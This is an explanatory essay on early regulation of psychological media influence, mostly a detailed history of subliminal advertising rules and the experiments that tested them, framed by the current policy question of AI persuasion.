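# Rules against harmful media influence made before the science was settled: subliminal advertising, children's advertising, loot boxes and AI persuasion

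## Acting before the evidence is in

Lawmakers and regulators have several times restricted a form of psychological influence before researchers agreed on whether it worked or did harm. In 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised a cinema's snack sales with hidden messages, and governments and broadcasters turned against subliminal messages, which are words, images or sounds too brief or faint to notice consciously. From the 1970s regulators in several countries took on advertising to children, partly because young children may not recognise that an advertisement is trying to sell them something. A third episode began in 2017 over loot boxes, which are video game items with chance-based contents that players buy with real money or with currency bought with real money.

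Lawmakers now face a similar choice about persuasion by artificial intelligence (AI). Chatbots can change people's opinions in experiments, and the European Union's (EU) AI Act already prohibits some manipulative techniques, which impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act early may entrench a rule that is useless or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported strong effects in the laboratory but little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or effective outside it. How long to wait depends partly on AI and partly on what happens to rules adopted early, and lawmakers have almost seventy years of experience with such rules.

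### Why the evidence comes late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, published the best-known account of this problem in 1980. He argued that early in the life of a technology, people can still change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, businesses, habits and other technologies have grown up around it, and control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that at this later stage people may know what is wrong and still lack the power to change it.

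The three episodes differ in how much money was at stake. No industry depended on subliminal advertising when it was banned, so the bans cost almost nothing. Advertising to children was already paying for children's television when regulators began to consider it, and loot boxes were a large source of income for game publishers.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse and continuing to monitor them afterwards, and he judged a choice partly by its "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistake. He had nuclear power and other large engineering projects in mind, but the advice also applies to rules, which can also turn out wrong. Genus and Stirling complain that he never explained who counts as an affected party, or how such people would be heard against powerful interests. This omission matters when the affected people are children.

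The strongest form of the dilemma is also false. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, regulators have managed many risks well because the mechanism of harm was familiar even when the technology was new. A new kind of engine, for example, still emits gases that chemists understand. Control is much harder when the harm depends on how people respond, as with smartphones and social media, or when one name covers a loose collection of capabilities, as with AI. Media influence is hard to control for the first reason, since it works entirely through how people respond, and AI persuasion is hard to control for both.

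The habits of researchers and politicians cause further delay. Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) describes a cycle that has repeated with radio, comic books, television, video games and social media. Children spend more and more time on a new technology, and adults begin to worry. Politicians take up the worry, which earns them headlines, and ask scientists to find a remedy. The scientists start almost from nothing, because no shared theory carries over from the previous medium. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children in general, and only later ask about particular children, particular content and the direction of influence. Before they finish, attention moves to a newer technology.

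Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, gives two examples. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped bring in restrictions on comics, but adolescent aggression remained a major problem.

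Alarm about a new technology is poor evidence that it is harmful. The study *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people with personal experience of a technology were less likely to believe that it corrupts the young, which suggests that some of the worry comes from unfamiliarity. Orben still thinks a seriously harmful technology will eventually come along, and she wants researchers to be able to spot it quickly.

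Companies add to the delay. Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argued in *Science* in 2025 that technology companies leave safety research to outside scientists while obstructing their access to data. Good evidence then doesn't arrive in time, governments lack grounds to regulate, and the companies have even less reason to pay for the research. Orben and Matias want policymakers to test remedies while the first evidence is still coming in, and to require less evidence for starting those tests when a company obstructs independent research. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that industries have used calls for firmer proof to delay regulation before, including tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They think the first AI rules should be ones that generate evidence.

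Radio drama and tobacco are popular precedents, but people who cite them already know how each story ended, so neither helps estimate how often early alarm proves right. The three episodes do not help either, because all of them led to rules or serious attempts at rules, and worries that faded without a rule leave little record.

### Association, cause and size

Two things are associated when they occur together more often than chance predicts. Suppose players who spend heavily on loot boxes also report more gambling problems. The spending may cause the problems, loot boxes may attract people who already gamble too much, or something else, such as impulsiveness, may cause both. Causal evidence shows that changing one thing changes another. It usually comes from an experiment in which researchers randomly decide who sees an advertisement, so that the groups differ in other respects only by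 chance. Sometimes it comes from a natural experiment, such as a law that takes effect on only one side of a border.

Observational studies and randomised trials can give different results. On social media, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, report that observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, contradictory or no effects. They are wary of treating the trials as conclusive, with some reason, since a trial that takes a few hundred people off an app for some weeks cannot measure what happens in a school where everyone is on it.

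Effect size is how large an influence is, as distinct from whether researchers can detect it. For two quantities that vary together, the usual measure is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation. The same correlation can look much larger as a difference between groups. If half of a population meets some influence and half shows some harm, a correlation of 0.3 means that the harm appears in 65% of those who met the influence and 35% of those who did not. Neither description shows that the influence caused the harm.

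Percentages need the same care. If the share of people who buy a product rises from 2% to 3% after a campaign, it has risen by one percentage point, which is a 50% increase. That means ten more buyers among 1,000 people, or 100,000 more among 10 million.

Effects of that size are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance threshold, an experiment needs roughly 3,800 people in each of two groups. An experiment with 100 people in each would nearly always miss the rise, so a null result would be very weak evidence that the advertisement does nothing.

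Orben wants researchers to specify which use of a technology they are studying, in whom and over what period, and the size and direction of the effect. Lawmakers would benefit from specifying the same things, because nobody can confirm or refute a premise as vague as "advertising harms children".

### The instruments

A government that decides to act can choose among several measures, some of which need much stronger evidence than others. An outright ban, such as Quebec's on advertising to children under 13, aims to remove the influence altogether and is the hardest to justify on thin evidence. It also makes further research difficult, because researchers in that place can then study the influence only by comparison with places that have no ban.

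Authorities can instead apply an existing law, as Belgium and the Netherlands did when they treated some loot boxes as illegal gambling. This is quick, and officials have to show only that a loot box fits the legal definition of gambling, not that it harms anyone. But the outcome then depends on wording that legislators chose without loot boxes in mind.

Time limits leave the influence lawful but keep it out of the hours when many children are watching, as Britain does with television advertising for unhealthy food. Disclosure gives people information without restricting the influence itself. The main example is disclosure of odds, a duty to tell players the probability of getting each item from a loot box. It costs little and is easy to withdraw, but it helps only people who read the figures, understand them and act on them. Companies or their trade bodies write and police industry rules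 themselves, often under threat of a law. These rules can appear within months, but the companies can weaken them once the threat has passed.

By Collingridge's standard, disclosure and industry rules are the prudent choice when little is known, because a mistake would do the least harm. They are probably also the least likely to change anything, and a government with a weak rule in place may feel it has dealt with the matter.

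### Precaution and the burden of proof

Much of the argument over early rules concerns the burden of proof, meaning whether supporters or opponents of a rule must produce the evidence. The usual case for acting first is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* states that scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to persuasion, the Wingspread version would require an advertiser to show that an advertisement is harmless, which is close to impossible because no set of studies can exclude every harm.

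The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is more moderate. Officials may invoke the principle only after identifying a potentially dangerous effect, and they should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. A single unverified claim like Vicary's would probably not have passed that evaluation. Any measures should be proportionate, take account of the costs of acting and of not acting, and remain open to review as the science develops. The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but warns that it may be disproportionate in other cases.

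According to *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex, consumers normally have to demonstrate the danger, except with medicines, pesticides and food additives. Authorities may shift the burden of proof to the producer case by case. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015) reported that the principle has no universally accepted definition, and that most experts do not think it in itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

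All of this guidance was developed for pollution, food and health. Persuasion differs legally because an advertisement is a form of expression, and in countries whose constitutions protect commercial expression, a government has to justify restricting it. Constitutional law therefore adds to the burden that the precautionary principle would lighten.

Orben objects more generally that the precautionary principle is extreme and laborious, and that its supporters are so preoccupied with harms that they overlook benefits. She would rather lawmakers decide early on partial evidence, then monitor the rule continually and correct it where it fails, which works only if the monitoring is actually done.

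### Four questions to ask of a rule

The check covers whether the rule stayed in force, whether anyone enforced it, whether it changed exposure or behaviour, and whether later research supported its premise.

A rule can end through repeal or a court judgment, or a regulator can back down before the rule takes effect. The best measure of enforcement is the compliance rate, the share of products or companies found to follow the rule when someone checks. Fines are a poorer measure, because an absence of fines may mean that everyone obeys or that nobody is checking.

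Changes in exposure or behaviour are the hardest to establish. Children may see fewer television advertisements after a rule because they have moved to online video, so a comparison with a similar place that has no rule is more informative than a comparison with the year before. Children may also see fewer advertisements for crisps and still eat just as many. Research on a rule's premise will most likely find that the influence is real but much smaller than lawmakers assumed.

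A rule has *held up* if it is still in force, companies mostly comply, exposure or behaviour has moved in the intended direction, and later research has not contradicted its premise. It has *lapsed* if a legislature repealed it, a court struck it down or a regulator withdrew it. A proposal that its sponsors abandoned also counts as lapsed. A rule has *misfired* if it is still in force but companies ignore it, they comply without any effect on what people see or do, or later research has contradicted its premise. A ban on something that never worked misfires in this sense even if it does no harm. Where nobody has measured compliance or exposure, the verdict remains undecided.

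Lawmakers can make a sensible decision on the evidence they have and still turn out to be wrong, just as a doctor can reasonably treat a suspected infection and then get a negative test. They can also act on a rumour and happen to be right, so later research doesn't settle whether they were justified in acting.

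## Subliminal advertising: the 1957 claim and the bans

On September 12, 1957, James Vicary held a press conference in New York to launch the Subliminal Projection Company. He told reporters that he had spent six weeks projecting two messages over the films at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, one telling the audience to eat popcorn and the other to drink Coca-Cola. He said each message appeared for 1/3,000 of a second, once every five seconds. He also said that about 45,000 people had attended during the test and that sales of both products had risen.

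Later writers disagree about which product's sales rose more, but in reports from the time the larger claimed rise was for popcorn. *Advertising Age*, as Saegert quotes it in *Advertising, Subliminal*, gave 57.5% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coca-Cola. Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) also gave 57.5% for popcorn, and Time gave 57.7% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coca-Cola. A later article in B&T, a trade magazine, reverses the products, with Coca-Cola up 57.7% and popcorn up 18.1%.

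Neither figure means much, because Vicary released no data and left out details that Saegert, a marketing scholar, says a reader would need to judge the claim. Vicary mentioned no comparison group that saw the films without the messages, and gave no earlier sales figures for weeks with similar weather, audiences and stocks of popcorn. He also did not say whether the extra sales came from new buyers, from regular buyers eating more, or from people who would otherwise have bought a Pepsi. If one customer in ten normally bought popcorn, a 57.5% rise would be about 58 more buyers per 1,000 people, and a change of film might account for that.

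Vicary claimed less for the technique than his critics did, saying that a hidden message could only remind people of something and could not make them act against their wishes. But Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, a bestseller about the psychological methods of advertisers, also came out in 1957, and the press was ready to believe the worst. Fullerton (2010), in *A virtual social H-bomb*, reviewed accounts from the time, judged many of the reactions "fearful and wildly overblown", and attributed this to the paranoid intellectual climate in the United States.

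The public may have been calmer than the commentators. In May 1958 Ralph Haber, a researcher at Yale, found that about 42% of the people he surveyed had heard of the technique. Those who had heard of it split evenly over whether it was ethical, and 69% said they would watch a programme even if they knew it contained hidden messages.

### Washington and the broadcasters

William Dawson, a Republican congressman from Utah, led the campaign for a ban. In October 1957 he asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, to investigate what he called the "secret pitch". According to Elliston's *The Subliminal Scares*, Dawson warned that the method, if used for politics, would be "made to order" for a totalitarian government. About 20 members of Congress sent inquiries to the FCC. A few citizens complained to the Federal Trade Commission,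 which polices false advertising, that somebody might use the technique to brainwash Americans with foreign ideologies.

John Doerfer, the FCC's chairman, doubted that the commission had complete authority over the technique, and the law forbade it to censor broadcasts. It could, however, review a station's programming as a whole, including its advertising, when the station applied to renew its licence. Some of the FCC's engineers doubted that the method would work on television. They estimated that a television picture stayed on the screen about a hundred times longer than Vicary's flash, so viewers would probably notice something, even if they could not read it. Vicary said he had solved the problem but declined to explain how. A few weeks later the FCC issued a public notice that asked broadcasters only for caution.

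House members introduced two bills in 1958 and a third in 1959 to restrict subliminal messages, but none left committee, according to Silverglate's *Subliminal Perception and the First Amendment* (1990).

The broadcasters moved faster. In November 1957 their trade body, soon to become the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), asked its 300 member stations not to use the technique while it considered the matter. Its memo did not address whether hidden messages worked. It warned that people might resent advertising that "affects people below their level of conscious awareness", and that this could hurt advertisers. By mid-January 1958 all three national television networks had banned the technique, and the NAB did the same in June.

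A few stations had already tried it or something close to it. Broadcasting's *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking* reported in November 1957 that WTWO, a television station in Bangor, Maine, had been running tests for two months. It superimposed the words "WRITE W-TWO" on one frame in every 250, about once every 11 seconds, during half of the programmes that invited letters. The station's president could not yet tell whether this brought in more letters. A radio station in Longview, Texas, was selling short spoken advertisements, laid over quiet music, for products such as children's shoes and the 1958 Chevrolet. Attentive listeners could hear these, so they were not strictly subliminal.

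The ban let broadcasters reassure viewers and Congress, and Vicary went to Washington to win them back. On January 13, 1958, he demonstrated his technique to the FCC, some members of Congress and then the press. According to Motion Picture Daily's *FCC Shown Subliminal* (1958), "Eat popcorn" appeared for a twentieth of a second every five seconds during a film, followed by "fight polio" in the same way. Nobody present noticed a flash. A twentieth of a second is 150 times as long as the exposure Vicary had claimed in the cinema, so this was not the method he had announced. The demonstration also showed only that people could miss the message, which hardly anyone doubted. Senator Charles Potter of Michigan joked that he wanted a hot dog, but he thought stations should keep the technique off television until there were federal regulations.

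During the visit, Vicary proposed that a station using hidden messages should announce this before the programme, show the message visibly, and make another announcement at the end. He said he would accept such regulation but would fight an outright ban up to the Supreme Court. Game publishers much later made a similar offer of disclosure in place of a ban for loot boxes, but nobody in Washington took up Vicary's proposal.

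Appel suggests in *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, a history published by the American advertising agencies' trade body, that the demonstration satisfied the officials and so prevented a legal ban on the technique. That explanation is probably too simple, since members of the House were still introducing bills a year later. The bills may have lost support because there was no evidence that the technique was being used or caused harm.

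### The claim collapses

Psychologists who had done similar experiments disputed Vicary's figures from the start, and nobody has replicated them. In 1962 Vicary called the whole thing a "gimmick" in an interview with *Advertising Age*. According to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*, his company had dissolved by then and he was working for the business information firm Dun & Bradstreet. Appel writes that Vicary eventually admitted to fabricating the results, and that some critics doubted he had run the test at all. Psychologists usually quote a slightly milder admission from the interview, that he had too little data to be meaningful and should not have used it for publicity. On either account, the 1957 scare had no sound evidence behind it.

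People continued to fear subliminal advertising after the evidence for it was discredited. Also in 1962, an announcer on the CBS game show *To Tell the Truth* told viewers that its closing credits contained subliminal messages. Many viewers and the FCC complained before the network explained that the announcement was a hoax.

The early bans were private, and neither the United States nor Britain had yet legislated on the strength of Vicary's claim. The best-known official rules, a British statute in 1964 and an American policy in 1974, came after the claim had collapsed, which raises the question of what lawmakers and regulators thought they were relying on.

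### Husker Du and the 1974 policy

The American policy began with a commercial for Husker Du, a children's memory game, which hundreds of television stations carried in the weeks before Christmas 1973. The words "GET IT" appeared four times in the 60-second commercial, for a single frame each time. According to a *New York Times* report of December 27, 1973, quoted by the blog The Analog Age, the NAB's code authority told stations that the commercial broke its rules. Most of them then edited out the frames. The distributor, Premium Corporation of America, also alerted stations after receiving complaints, and blamed "an exuberant but misguided young man" at the production house in Minneapolis.

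The industry rule worked fifteen years after the NAB adopted it. The code authority identified the breach, and most stations corrected it before the government did anything. But the NAB abandoned its television code in 1983 after the Justice Department brought an antitrust case against other parts of it, so the rule ended for reasons unrelated to subliminal advertising.

Viewers had also complained to the FCC, which issued a public notice on January 24, 1974 declaring that broadcasts using subliminal techniques were contrary to the public interest. CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt* quotes the central sentence from a later FCC letter: "Whether effective or not, such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive."

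With those first four words the FCC set aside the question of whether subliminal messages work, which had dominated the debate in 1957. It reasoned that a station holds its licence on condition that it serves the public interest, and that deliberately deceiving the audience is incompatible with that. Hiding a message from the people it addresses is an attempt to influence them without their knowledge, which is deceptive whether or not it succeeds.

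Because the rule targets deception, the FCC has to show only that somebody deliberately put a hidden message in a broadcast. A rule against harm would have required it to show that subliminal messages change what people do, which it could not have done in 1974. Later experiments cannot refute the basis for the rule, because the FCC never claimed that the messages worked. The results can still affect how much the rule matters, since deception that never succeeds does little damage.

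The argument does not apply to messages that the station has announced, as Vicary wanted. It also depends on intention, and the FCC simply asserted that such broadcasts "clearly" have a deceptive one. But a film editor may insert a single frame for rhythm or as a joke, and horror directors have used brief images to unsettle audiences who know they have come to be frightened.

A law review note from 1982–83, *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, argued for a ban on different grounds. Its argument was that courts and legislatures need not wait for definitive scientific evidence that hidden messages damage health. Much of its evidence came from Wilson Bryan Key, whose 1973 book *Subliminal Seduction* accused advertisers of hiding the word "sex" in pictures of ice cubes and elsewhere. If Key's claims are not credible, the note's case for precaution is much weaker, but the FCC's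 argument does not depend on them.

Silverglate came to nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that the First Amendment covers subliminal artistic expression. Music, painting and ordinary conversation all contain elements that people take in without noticing, so he thought a law against subliminal content would be vague or far too broad. He added that a government would struggle to prove the harm that might justify a restriction, because nobody can measure the effects. This is a serious objection to a law based on harm. It has less force against the FCC's policy as applied to a toy commercial, because American courts do not protect misleading commercial advertising. Political advertising has much stronger protection.

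One court considered whether the First Amendment protects subliminal messages. The parents of two young men in Nevada sued the rock band Judas Priest, alleging that hidden words on the album *Stained Class* had led to one suicide and one attempted suicide. In 1989 the judge refused to dismiss the case, holding that subliminal messages had no First Amendment protection because they were intended to influence listeners without their knowledge and so gave them nothing to weigh or debate. Like the FCC, the judge relied on the messages' purpose and did not need to decide whether they worked. But to win damages, the parents had to prove that the words had caused the suicide and the attempt. They lost at trial in 1990.

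### Wichita and "RATS"

The FCC has authority only over its licence holders, not over cinemas, where Vicary claimed to have run his test, or shops, some of which were playing hidden messages against shoplifting by the early 1980s. One supplier charged $4,800 a year for a device that mixed "I am honest. I will not steal" into the background music. Alcohol was an exception, because the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms held a hearing on subliminal advertising in 1981 and later prohibited the techniques in advertisements for alcoholic drinks.

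The FCC made an exception to its policy in 1978, when it allowed a television station to carry a hidden message as an emergency measure. Time reported that the station was KAKE-TV of Wichita, Kansas. Police were looking for a serial killer who called himself BTK, and the message urged him to contact the chief of police. He did not, and police only arrested him in 2005.

The exception is hard to reconcile with the FCC's reasoning in 1974. If hidden messages are wrong because they deceive, a message aimed at a murderer is also wrong, because it deceives every other viewer. The FCC must have thought that the message might work and that the chance of catching him outweighed the deception. In practice, it treated deception as a strong reason against a broadcast but not an absolute bar. It had returned to weighing benefits, which requires some view about effects.

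The best-known test came in the 2000 presidential election. The Republican National Committee ran a commercial attacking Al Gore's prescription drug plan, in which the word "bureaucrats" appeared in pieces. For one frame, the letters "RATS" appeared alone in large type. A Democrat in Seattle noticed something odd, and a frame-by-frame replay showed the word plainly. The commercial had by then aired for about two weeks.

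Senators Ron Wyden and John Breaux, both Democrats, complained to the FCC. According to CBS News' *Dems Rat Out Bush To FCC*, George W. Bush replied that "one frame out of 900" hardly made a conspiracy, and said he was convinced it was unintentional. Republican officials said the flash was meant to make the commercial more visually interesting. On that account, someone put the word there on purpose but did not mean to send a hidden message, and the FCC's policy depends on that distinction.

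The FCC had no power over the party or the campaign. It wrote instead to 217 television stations that might have carried the commercial, asking whether they had broadcast it, how often, and whether anyone there had known about the word. It also reminded them of the 1974 policy and said it had reached no conclusion. The FCC's enforcement bureau closed the matter in 2001 without imposing a penalty, in a letter to the senators catalogued as *Honorable Ron Wyden and Honorable John B. Breaux*.

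That outcome follows fairly directly from the policy. The FCC had no authority over the people who made the commercial, and a station that had not noticed a single frame could hardly have intended to deceive its viewers. The policy would apply to a station that knowingly hid a message in its own broadcasts, but stations have little reason to do that. It is unclear how much of the restraint is due to the policy. In a 1994 survey by Martha Rogers and Christine Seiler, advertising workers and their clients generally said that they did not use subliminal messages, but they had an obvious interest in saying so. Saegert argues more persuasively that a hidden message would have to get past the client, the agency, the lawyers and the network, any of whom could expose it.

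The FCC's 1974 notice, which newspapers usually describe as a ban, is closer to a warning about how the agency would regard a station when its licence came up for renewal. It is not based on any statute that mentions subliminal messages, and for half a century it appeared in the federal code only as a short entry, section 73.4250.

### The 2025 deletion

FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* reproduces the entry as it stood in January 2025. The entry then consisted of two references, one to the 1974 notice and one to an FCC information bulletin of November 1977. In August 2025, under its "Delete, Delete, Delete" deregulation drive, the FCC voted to remove the entry along with the rest of a long list of policies in the same part of the code.

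The deletion did not repeal the policy. In the order that removed the list, *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025), the FCC explained that the list existed "solely for purpose of reference and convenience" and that removing it "will not eliminate the policies at issue". The FCC also said that many of the listed documents were out of date. Its examples concerned children's programming, loud commercials, hidden payments to broadcasters and political broadcasting, and it did not describe the notice on subliminal messages as outdated.

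The FCC used a direct final rule, a fast procedure under which a change takes effect automatically unless someone raises a significant objection. It published the change in the Federal Register on August 20, 2025, as *Delete, Delete, Delete; Removal of Obsolete Regulations*. The public had until September 9 to object, and the change was due to take effect on October 20. The agency promised to publish a withdrawal if it received a significant objection, and said it did not expect to publish a confirmation if nobody commented. No withdrawal appears to have followed, so the entry has very probably been out of the code since October 20.

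A broadcaster's lawyer searching the code will no longer find the policy, and has to know that a notice from 1974 exists. Because the policy is a statement of policy and not a regulation, a future FCC could also drop it without the public consultation that repealing a regulation normally requires.

### Britain, the EU and Australia

Britain went further than the United States and put its ban into an Act of Parliament. The advertising trade again acted first. In 1958 the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, the professional body for British agencies, examined the technique and told its members not to use it. The Television Act 1964 then made the regulator of commercial television responsible for keeping such messages off the air.

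The Act covered any technical device which, "by using images of very brief duration or by any other means", exploits the possibility of influencing members of an audience without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has been done. This wording has much the same effect as the FCC's "whether effective or not". A broadcaster breaks the rule by exploiting a possibility, so the regulator need not show that the message influenced anyone. The words "or fully aware" also extend the rule beyond strictly subliminal messages, since a viewer might notice a flicker without grasping what it was.

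Parliament has kept most of this wording. The Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom, the present regulator, to set standards that exclude techniques of this kind. The Act drops the reference to brief images and protects listeners as well as viewers, so it covers hidden sounds on the radio. Ofcom repeats the requirement in its Broadcasting Code for programmes. The separate code for broadcast advertisements still prohibits "images of very brief duration" that influence people without their full awareness. The rule has lasted more than sixty years, through several rewrites of broadcasting law, and the industry has had little reason to campaign against it.

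Australian commercial television has relied on an industry code, which the stations write and a government regulator registers. The code in force in the 2000s barred attempts to convey information by messages "below or near the threshold of normal awareness". In 2007 the television programme *Media Watch* reported that Network Ten had cut single frames of sponsors' logos into its broadcast of the ARIA music awards. If the code had covered only messages that nobody can notice, a station could have defended such frames by showing that some viewers had noticed them. That defence would fail under the actual code because it also covered messages near the threshold.

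*Media Watch* exposed the logos as Democrats had exposed "RATS", by going through a recording frame by frame. Anyone with a recorder can now do this, which makes visual messages easier to police than they were in 1957. But pausing the picture would not reveal words superimposed at very low contrast over ordinary film, a technique *First Amendment Dialogue* warned of in the early 1980s.

Unlike the British rule, the European one applies only to advertising and other commercial content. The Television without Frontiers Directive of 1989 prohibited subliminal techniques in television advertising, and its replacement, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, keeps the prohibition for television and on-demand services. A 2018 revision extended it to advertisements that video-sharing platforms sell themselves. Member states must write the rule into national law and enforce it. The directives do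 not define a subliminal technique, and the prohibition applies whether or not the technique works or does harm. EU lawmakers added conditions about both when they used the same phrase in the AI Act.

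## What later experiments found about subliminal messages

In 1958 the Advertising Research Foundation, a research body for the American advertising trade, pressed Vicary for the data from his cinema test and a detailed description of his procedure, but he never published them. According to *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (Pratkanis, 1992), one of the most detailed accounts of the test appeared in a magazine for schoolchildren. Henry Link, president of the Psychological Corporation, challenged Vicary to repeat the test under controlled conditions, supervised by an independent research firm. In the repeat test, sales of Coca-Cola and popcorn did not change.

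Broadcasters also ran tests. In 1956, a year before Vicary's press conference, the BBC flashed a four-word news item and asked viewers to identify it. *First Amendment Dialogue*, the law review note that argued for a ban, reports that of 430 people who replied, 150 said they had seen the message and 20 got it right. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation tested whether a message could make viewers act. During a popular Sunday-night programme it flashed "Phone Now" 352 times in half an hour, about once every five seconds, which was also Vicary's rate. Telephone use did not rise, and nobody called the station.

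The Canadian broadcaster also asked viewers to guess the message. Nearly 500 wrote in and none guessed correctly, but almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty during the programme. They had presumably heard about the popcorn. The letters are weak evidence, because only interested viewers wrote in and many people would have been hungry or thirsty on a Sunday evening anyway. But they suggest that people can feel an influence because they expect one, an idea that later researchers tested properly.

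By 1992 Anthony Pratkanis, a social psychologist in California, had collected more than 200 academic papers on subliminal processes. He accepted that people can take in some information unconsciously, but found no clear evidence in the papers that hidden messages change behaviour. But the idea had spread among the public. In the early 1980s, 81% of Americans in one survey had heard of subliminal advertising, about twice the share in 1958, and more than two-thirds of those believed that it sold products.

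### Tapes with swapped labels

Around 1990, American companies were selling audio tapes with hidden messages that supposedly improved memory, self-esteem and much else. The industry was worth more than $50 million. Unlike the cinema test, the tapes were a product that researchers could buy and try out on volunteers.

Pratkanis, Jay Eskenazi and Anthony Greenwald used posters and newspaper advertisements in Santa Cruz to recruit people who wanted help from subliminal tapes. The volunteers took three tests of memory and three of self-esteem. Each received a tape at random and listened to it every day for five weeks. All the tapes played classical music, and the makers said the self-esteem tapes also contained inaudible sentences such as "I have high self-worth and high self-esteem". The researchers had put the wrong label on half the tapes, so some people who thought they were working on their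 memory were listening to a self-esteem tape, and vice versa.

Swapping the labels separates the effect of the hidden words from the effect of believing in them. If the words worked, people who listened to a self-esteem tape would gain self-esteem whatever the label said. The tapes improved neither memory nor self-esteem, but people tended to believe they had improved in whatever the label promised.

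*Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991), by Greenwald, Eric Spangenberg, Pratkanis and Eskenazi, reported three experiments with 237 people on tapes that claimed to improve memory or self-esteem. Neither kind of tape had its claimed effect. Participants' scores rose somewhat on both memory and self-esteem, which the researchers attributed to a general placebo effect, though practice at the tests could also have helped. More than a third of the participants wrongly thought they had improved in the area named on the label. A regulator therefore could not have judged whether the messages worked by relying on satisfied customers or on complaints from people who felt manipulated.

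A committee of psychologists working for the US Department of Defense, led by Robert Bjork of UCLA, had reached a similar view in 1990, reporting "neither theoretical foundation nor experimental evidence" that the tapes were effective. Even a group of psychologists who thought that some subliminal effects were real wrote in Skeptical Inquirer (1999) that research had convincingly shown that self-help tapes, backward messages in music and words hidden in pictures do not work.

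### Pooling the advertising experiments

Self-help tapes are very different from popcorn advertisements, and the experiments closest to advertising were mostly too small to detect a modest effect. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate experiments into one estimate, can partly make up for this. In *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, Trappey (1996) gathered experiments that tested whether a hidden word or picture changed people's choices of products such as rice, perfume and cameras. The analysis included 23 results from nine articles. It left out Vicary's test because he had never supplied the necessary statistics.

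For each result, Trappey took the average difference between people who received the hidden message and people who did not, and divided it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, a value of 0.2 for this ratio, called *d*, is small and 0.8 is large. The combined *d* was 0.0045, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.07, so the messages had no detectable effect. But the 23 results differed more than chance would explain, largely because of two from a 1987 experiment on hidden sexual images, in which people tended to prefer the pictures without them. When Trappey removed those two, *d* rose to 0.12, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.19, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06, or to 53% of one group choosing the product against 47% of the other.

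Both figures are less reliable than they appear. Trappey's total of 3,565 participants is the sum of all 23 rows, but several rows appear to describe the same people. One group of 106 seems to be counted ten times and another of 425 four times, so the real number may be nearer 1,300 and the intervals should be wider. Trappey also gives one result, from 355 people, a minus sign but marks it as significant support for subliminal advertising. If the minus sign is a mistake, the combined figure rises from almost zero to about 0.06, or to just under 0.2 without the two outliers.

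All these estimates are small. An experiment would need about 1,150 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.12, and none in the collection came close to that size.

### Thirsty people and drink brands

In 1970, Del Hawkins reported that hidden messages could make people rate themselves as thirstier. According to *Advertising, Subliminal*, he withdrew the claim after he and Sharon Beatty failed to replicate it in 1989. Even so, the most interesting results involved thirst.

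In 2002 Erin Strahan, Steven Spencer and Mark Zanna argued that earlier researchers had left out motivation. They flashed words related to thirst, which affected how much participants drank and how persuasive they found a drink advertisement, but only if they were already thirsty. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, tested a brand name. While participants did a visual task on a computer, the researchers flashed "Lipton Ice" 25 times to one group and a meaningless string of the same letters to another. Participants then chose between Lipton Ice and a common mineral water. Those shown the brand name chose Lipton Ice more often, but again only if they were thirsty.

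Further experiments narrowed the conditions under which a flashed brand name could influence people. Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues reported in 2011 that it could move thirsty people only towards a drink that was not already their habitual choice. In another experiment, described in The Psychologist, Verwijmeren's team tested 173 students and showed all but a control group the name 7-Up or Nestea for 17 thousandths of a second. The researchers had warned half of the students who saw a name that a hidden message was coming and could affect them, and the warning protected the thirsty ones. A 2015 study also found the effect among thirsty people in a simulated shop, but it vanished when 15 minutes passed between the flash and the choice.

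These results fit together reasonably well. A thirsty person is already looking for a drink, and the flashed message may bring one drink to mind a little sooner. Someone who isn't thirsty isn't looking for a drink, so the message has no search to influence. A regular buyer of the brand would have thought of it anyway, and someone who expects a hidden message can discount the impulse. On this account, the message makes one way of satisfying an existing desire slightly more likely, for a few minutes at most, but does not create the desire.

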